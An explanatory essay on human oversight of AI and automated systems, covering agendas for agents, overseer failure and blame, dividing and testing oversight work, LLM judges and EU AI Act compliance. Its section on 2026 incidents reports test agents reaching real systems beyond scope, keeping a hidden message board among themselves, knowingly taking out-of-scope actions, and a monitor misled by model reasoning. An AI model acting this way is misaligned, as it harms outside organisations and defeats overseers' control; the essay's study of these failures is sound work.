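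In Sheridan's terms, the supervisor plans and instructs before the run and learns after it. During the run, the supervisor monitors and intervenes mostly when a condition in the agenda requires it. For the hospital's routing software, the agenda might be that the agent must not delete anything on the shared server, should delay a release rather than lose a scan, and must stop if a test needs real patient data.

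The preference for a late release exists because rules can't cover everything. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the next action, from distal ones, such as a person's plans, values and professional duties. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction and still fail to follow its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A human assistant learns such priorities through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that agents have no reliable equivalent to this process, so people have to state their priorities explicitly.

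The proposal's example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while a monthly review of patterns would miss a breach of confidence in a single email. The leader could include a rule in the agent's agenda against ever discussing unpublished work with journalists. But she has to foresee the problem, and if she leaves the rule out, she will revise the agenda only after the agent has sent the email.

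Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. This seems reasonable for a research leader who chose her own agent and its settings, but it is harder to accept for a hospital programmer whose employer chose both.

The account is philosophical, and nobody has yet shown that agendas reduce harm. The evidence from Claude Code is mixed, since users examine plans more critically than single actions but often grant very broad standing permissions. Baum and colleagues expect failures in specifying the agenda, in translating it for the agent, in the agent's compliance, and in the inspection afterwards. The request to clean up old branches failed at the first or second of these stages. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 show what can go wrong at the other stages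 as well.

### How companies learned what their agents had done

In these incidents, models undergoing cybersecurity tests acted on real systems outside the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of how they found out:

| Case | First known event | When the company understood | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 May | 20 July | A security alert on 19 July |
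| Anthropic, three incidents | April | 24 July | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | Staff were collecting records for outside investigators |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already seen some of the signs in late May, when it noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know about the board or what it meant. Staff repaired and rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had a new board. They later acted on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, before OpenAI had recognised that its own models were involved.

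In terms of the six activities, people detected an anomaly in May and repaired a fault in July, but nobody connected the two and recognised the larger failure. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

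No person could have kept up by reading each action. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each would have needed 147 hours.

Anthropic's main problem was that few people or programs were checking its test runs. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automatic reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the first three incidents to six test runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. The company also could not rely on the affected organisations to report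 the incidents, since the two it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Even the full search missed a set of records that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per record, that review would have taken one person about 85 working years. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

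Finding the right record didn't settle what had happened. In July Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs had the same weakness, flagging only about 1% of one model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A human reviewer might therefore do well to read what an agent did before reading its stated reasons.

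Stating the limits accurately and fully would probably have helped. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, which was untrue, and did not specify which systems they could target. When researchers replayed one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state what is allowed, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

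OpenAI's case is less encouraging for anticipatory oversight. Some agents reasoned that an action was probably outside their permitted scope and took it anyway. Clearer rules alone might not have prevented this failure of compliance.

Approval fatigue explains little of this, because nobody was approving the agents' actions. A related problem appeared in Anthropic's training programme, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. The company has not said whether they were tired, rushed or simply mistaken. Other companies have had similar incidents. Meta confirmed one to Fortune (2026), and Willison notes that Google confirmed its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems.

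For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In May and July, the tests continued when people were unsure. An agent working at the pace Hugging Face recorded could still take nearly 150 more actions in those 30 minutes.

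## Whether people can do this work and how it can be shared

Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. Many government policies rely on people in a similar position to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials stay free to depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

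### The case against relying on overseers

Green argues that people often can't do what these policies require. They accept wrong outputs, override correct ones and misjudge how fair an algorithm is. He doubts that training or explanations will fix this, because their benefits in studies have been inconsistent. In remarks to the Financial Times, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he points out that overseers also work to tight schedules and have many cases to review.

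In Green's view, requiring oversight that doesn't work can do more harm than requiring none. A human overseer makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so an agency may adopt a tool it should have rejected. If the tool harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to prevent the harm.

The evidence on error detection mostly supports the first part of this argument. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, but the child welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. It is harder to test whether overseers make bad systems acceptable, because a researcher would need to know whether the agency would have adopted the system without overseers.

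### When the overseer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the self-driving mode disabled the car's own automatic braking. Elish questions whether the driver's job made sense,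 since people are bad at taking over suddenly from automation.

Operators in a moral crumple zone may have made real mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that they should have left running. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Early news reports mostly blamed human error.

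Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish thinks timing mattered, because investigators had spent months on the fault before the public heard of it. The technicians also couldn't have known about the overdose, because the machine indicated it had not delivered the dose.

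Rules for certifying a system can create a crumple zone before any accident happens. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the crew then loses control, those rules count the failure as the crew's. A hospital could make the same mistake by checking that the head CT tool has an override button and treating every missed bleed as the radiologist's fault.

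### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues agree that oversight often fails but don't want to give up on it. They name four conditions an overseer needs to meet to reduce risk. They don't match these conditions to particular activities, so the last column is an inference.

| Condition | What it requires of the overseer | Activities it seems to limit most |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Intervening |
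| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Recognising failures, spotting manipulation, judging fairness |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the job | Monitoring |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk and takes other people's interests into account | Judging fairness, intervening |

A British case shows what happens when overseers lack causal power. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Its members could not have intervened even if they had understood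 every flaw in the algorithm.

Epistemic access matters for all six activities, but it is hardest to get when the evidence is spread over many cases or somebody is hiding it. Self-control is most likely to fail during long periods of monitoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

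A second role can undermine an overseer's good intentions when its duties conflict with oversight. For example, a hiring manager has a duty to invite the best candidates, but she may be able to correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting candidates who look weaker.

An overseer needs all four conditions at once, so more training won't make up for a broken stop button. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together also make her morally responsible. This suggests that we can recognise a moral crumple zone before an accident by checking whether an organisation plans to hold someone responsible who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent the harm.

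This only partly answers Green, because the four conditions describe when oversight would work, not how often organisations meet them or could afford to. Green could accept all four and still object that governments rely on overseers without checking for any of them. The two sides mostly disagree about how much to expect of oversight before anyone has tested it.

### Dividing the work

Green would move much of the responsibility from individuals to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Such a review could have stopped the Ofqual algorithm before anyone received a grade. But it can't replace the person who watches an approved system, since a good tool can drift after approval. It also requires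 evidence that may not exist for a new tool, so an agency might have to run a trial first.

The simplest way to divide the work within an organisation is to have different people use the system and oversee it. That removes the hiring manager's conflict of interest, though a separate overseer will know less about each case. An organisation also has to staff every level of oversight. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how this went wrong at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to decide, grew by only 32%, so the load per chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1 on average. Similarly, a hospital that hires more radiologists to check the CT tool could overload the one senior colleague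 they consult.

Two people can also check the same output. If two radiologists each catch 70% of the tool's errors and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them will catch 91%. But each may check less carefully because she knows the other is checking too. If their individual rates fall to 50%, the pair will catch 75%, only five percentage points more than one of them would catch alone. If their rates fall below about 45%, the pair will catch fewer errors than one radiologist working alone, even though the hospital believes it is better protected.

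The hospital can reduce this risk by having them judge without seeing each other's verdicts and by measuring each one's results. Separate judgments may still share a source of error. Gan and Gan mention a reviewer and an AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material.

Software can screen outputs and pass only some of them to people. Sterz and colleagues suggest a hiring tool that leaves applicants out of human review if their evaluation was obviously fair. In another method they describe, the AI system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system decides alone if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person picks from the set. Limiting people's choices this way has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

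Screening can help a great deal when errors are rare. The radiologist who caught 70% of errors and objected to 5% of correct outputs raised the number of wrong answers per 1,000 from 20 to 55 when the hospital reversed every output she disputed. Suppose software instead passes her only the 200 most doubtful scans, which include 18 of the 20 errors. At the same rates, she will catch about 13 errors and object to about nine correct outputs, leaving about 16 or 17 wrong answers. She now prevents more errors than she causes and reads a fifth as many scans.

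That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the correct outputs that look doubtful to the software may also look doubtful to her. Nobody reviews the two errors that the software lets through unless someone reads a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag.

### What automated overseers get wrong

Some organisations go further and have one language model judge another's work. The judging model often receives a record of the steps the other model says it took, and one worry is that a long, confident record will fool it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user who had several requirements, such as price, food and service. Half the recommendations failed exactly one requirement, and in each of those cases the judging model could see a customer review that revealed the problem.

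The researchers varied only the record and the labels on the evidence. Some recommendations came with no record and others with a short or detailed one. The most elaborate version included a claim that the assistant had double-checked one requirement, which was the one that wrong recommendations broke.

The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever the record. But without labels showing which restaurant each review was about, they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when there was no record and 60% when the record was most elaborate. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while their criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The longer records made them readier to object but didn't clearly reduce their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Anthropic's human testers had the opposite problem and needed very strong evidence before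 they refused anything.

The models differed widely. The worst, Qwen3-next-80b, rejected 58% of correct recommendations without a record and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

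Without labels, about 60% of the false alarms cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Adding the labels cut Qwen's false alarm rate with the most elaborate record from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, more detailed records increased false alarms in three of the five models. Some models counted a requirement as failed when no review confirmed it.

False alarms on this scale would defeat the purpose of an automated overseer. If 2% of 1,000 outputs were wrong and the average rates with the longest record carried over, the models would send people about 608 outputs to check, of which 20 would be wrong. The rates may not carry over, because 19 restaurant tasks are a narrow test and stronger models have since appeared. Because the evidence was always in view, the experiment can't show whether a polished record would hide an error that is harder to find.

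### Keeping the skill to check

If software does most of the checking, people get less practice for when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues looked for such an effect in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Gan and Gan report that the study covered several centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors detected adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

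The main doubt is whether the groups compared were alike. The study, published in 2025, was observational, so the fall of about a fifth may partly reflect healthier patients or less effort in examinations without AI. The study doesn't show that the doctors had lost skill, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

Gan and Gan built a model of how much checking skill an organisation would choose to keep. It measures skill in squared sensitivity, because independent sources of evidence then simply add up:

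$$d'^2 = \text{untrained ability} + \text{trained skill} + \text{automated checker}$$

Practice costs time, and skill fades without it. When the automated checker is good, a little more human skill prevents few additional errors, so an organisation that minimises its costs will pay for less practice. These are the simulated results for three checkers, with false alarms fixed at 5%:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
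|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker is the worst off when that checker fails, even though its managers foresaw the loss of skill and bear the full cost of errors. It is still better off on average, because failures are uncommon. A hospital that can't accept catching only a fifth of errors on a bad day therefore has to set a minimum and pay for it. Guaranteeing that at least 50% of errors are always caught raised simulated costs by about 15% with the best checker and did not raise them with the other two.

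The minimum has to last until help arrives. If people lose a share $1-q$ of their trained skill each period and new training takes $L$ periods to count, they need to start with

$$K_{\text{start}} = \frac{K_{\text{required}}}{q^{\,L-1}}$$

Suppose the hospital wants its radiologists to catch 70% of errors without the automated checker, at a false alarm rate of 5%. If they lose 10% of their trained skill a month and new training takes four months to take effect, they have to start with about 37% more trained skill than the target requires. They would then catch about 81% of errors in the first month. If they started at exactly 70%, they would catch about 59% by the fourth month.

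The monthly loss is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one for people who check AI. The formula also assumes the radiologists get no useful practice during those months, although reading scans unaided would probably give them some. The hospital has other options, such as postponing decisions that can wait or accepting more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased the weakest organisation's initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

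Some industries already require regular practice. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. An operator who misses the shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, but with a minimum based on how many errors they need to catch, because someone can attend for the required hours without learning anything.

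### Testing overseers

The most direct test is to plant known errors among correct outputs and count both hits and false alarms. A precise estimate takes many cases. With 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so a radiologist who scores 2.17 could plausibly have a true value anywhere from 1.7 to 2.7. At a false alarm rate of 5%, she would catch between half and five-sixths of errors. Using 400 correct outputs instead of 100 lowers the standard error to about 0.16 in Gan and Gan's example.

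If an employer tests people on cases of which half contain errors, errors are far more common than in their normal work, which can make them more willing to object. To plant 100 errors while keeping them at 2% of the total, a hospital with 20,000 scans a year would need to use 5,000 of them. Most departments will have to pool results from several people and won't be able to measure each person's performance precisely.

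Testing the same people with and without the automated checker gives more information. In Gan and Gan's example, people have a d′ of 1.65 alone and the checker has 2.5. If the two use independent evidence and people combine it well, they should reach about 2.99 together. If they reach only 2.5, the same as the checker alone, people may be deferring to the checker, or their evidence may duplicate the checker's.

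Planted errors test only how well people find that kind of error, so other oversight activities need other tests. A hospital could replay outputs from a deliberately broken copy of its AI tool to see whether staff recognise the failure, or switch the tool off in a drill and time how long they take to restore safe working.

### Why compliance is hard to certify

A regulator can use a checklist or an experiment to test whether a company's oversight is effective, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it to be. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why neither is enough. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has heard of automation bias, but not whether the overseer would press the button. An experiment can show that, but it needs specialists and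 money, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment after staff or software change.

They suggest running experiments when a checklist leaves doubt. Someone still has to define what result is good enough. Without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible, while a small business may avoid AI because it can't tell whether it would comply.

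The AI Act also divides responsibility for automation bias awkwardly between the provider of a system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent overseers and support them, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a similar duty into that article. Otherwise a provider could meet its duty with a warning in the manual, and nobody would have to deal with reviewers being rushed.

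A court would also struggle to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. An overseer who catches 70% of errors misses the other 30% even when she is trying, so one accepted error is weak evidence of automation bias. The court often won't know the right decision either. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that calls its hiring tool fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If a company invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the tool fails the provider's test. Inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. But the overseer may reasonably think the original shortlist was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold.

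Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, the only workable proof is testimony from experts who examine the conditions under which people worked. Good records are therefore essential. Time stamps showing that a reviewer approved 40 files in two minutes would be fairly strong evidence that she wasn't checking them, but a bleed missed after five minutes with the scan would prove very little.
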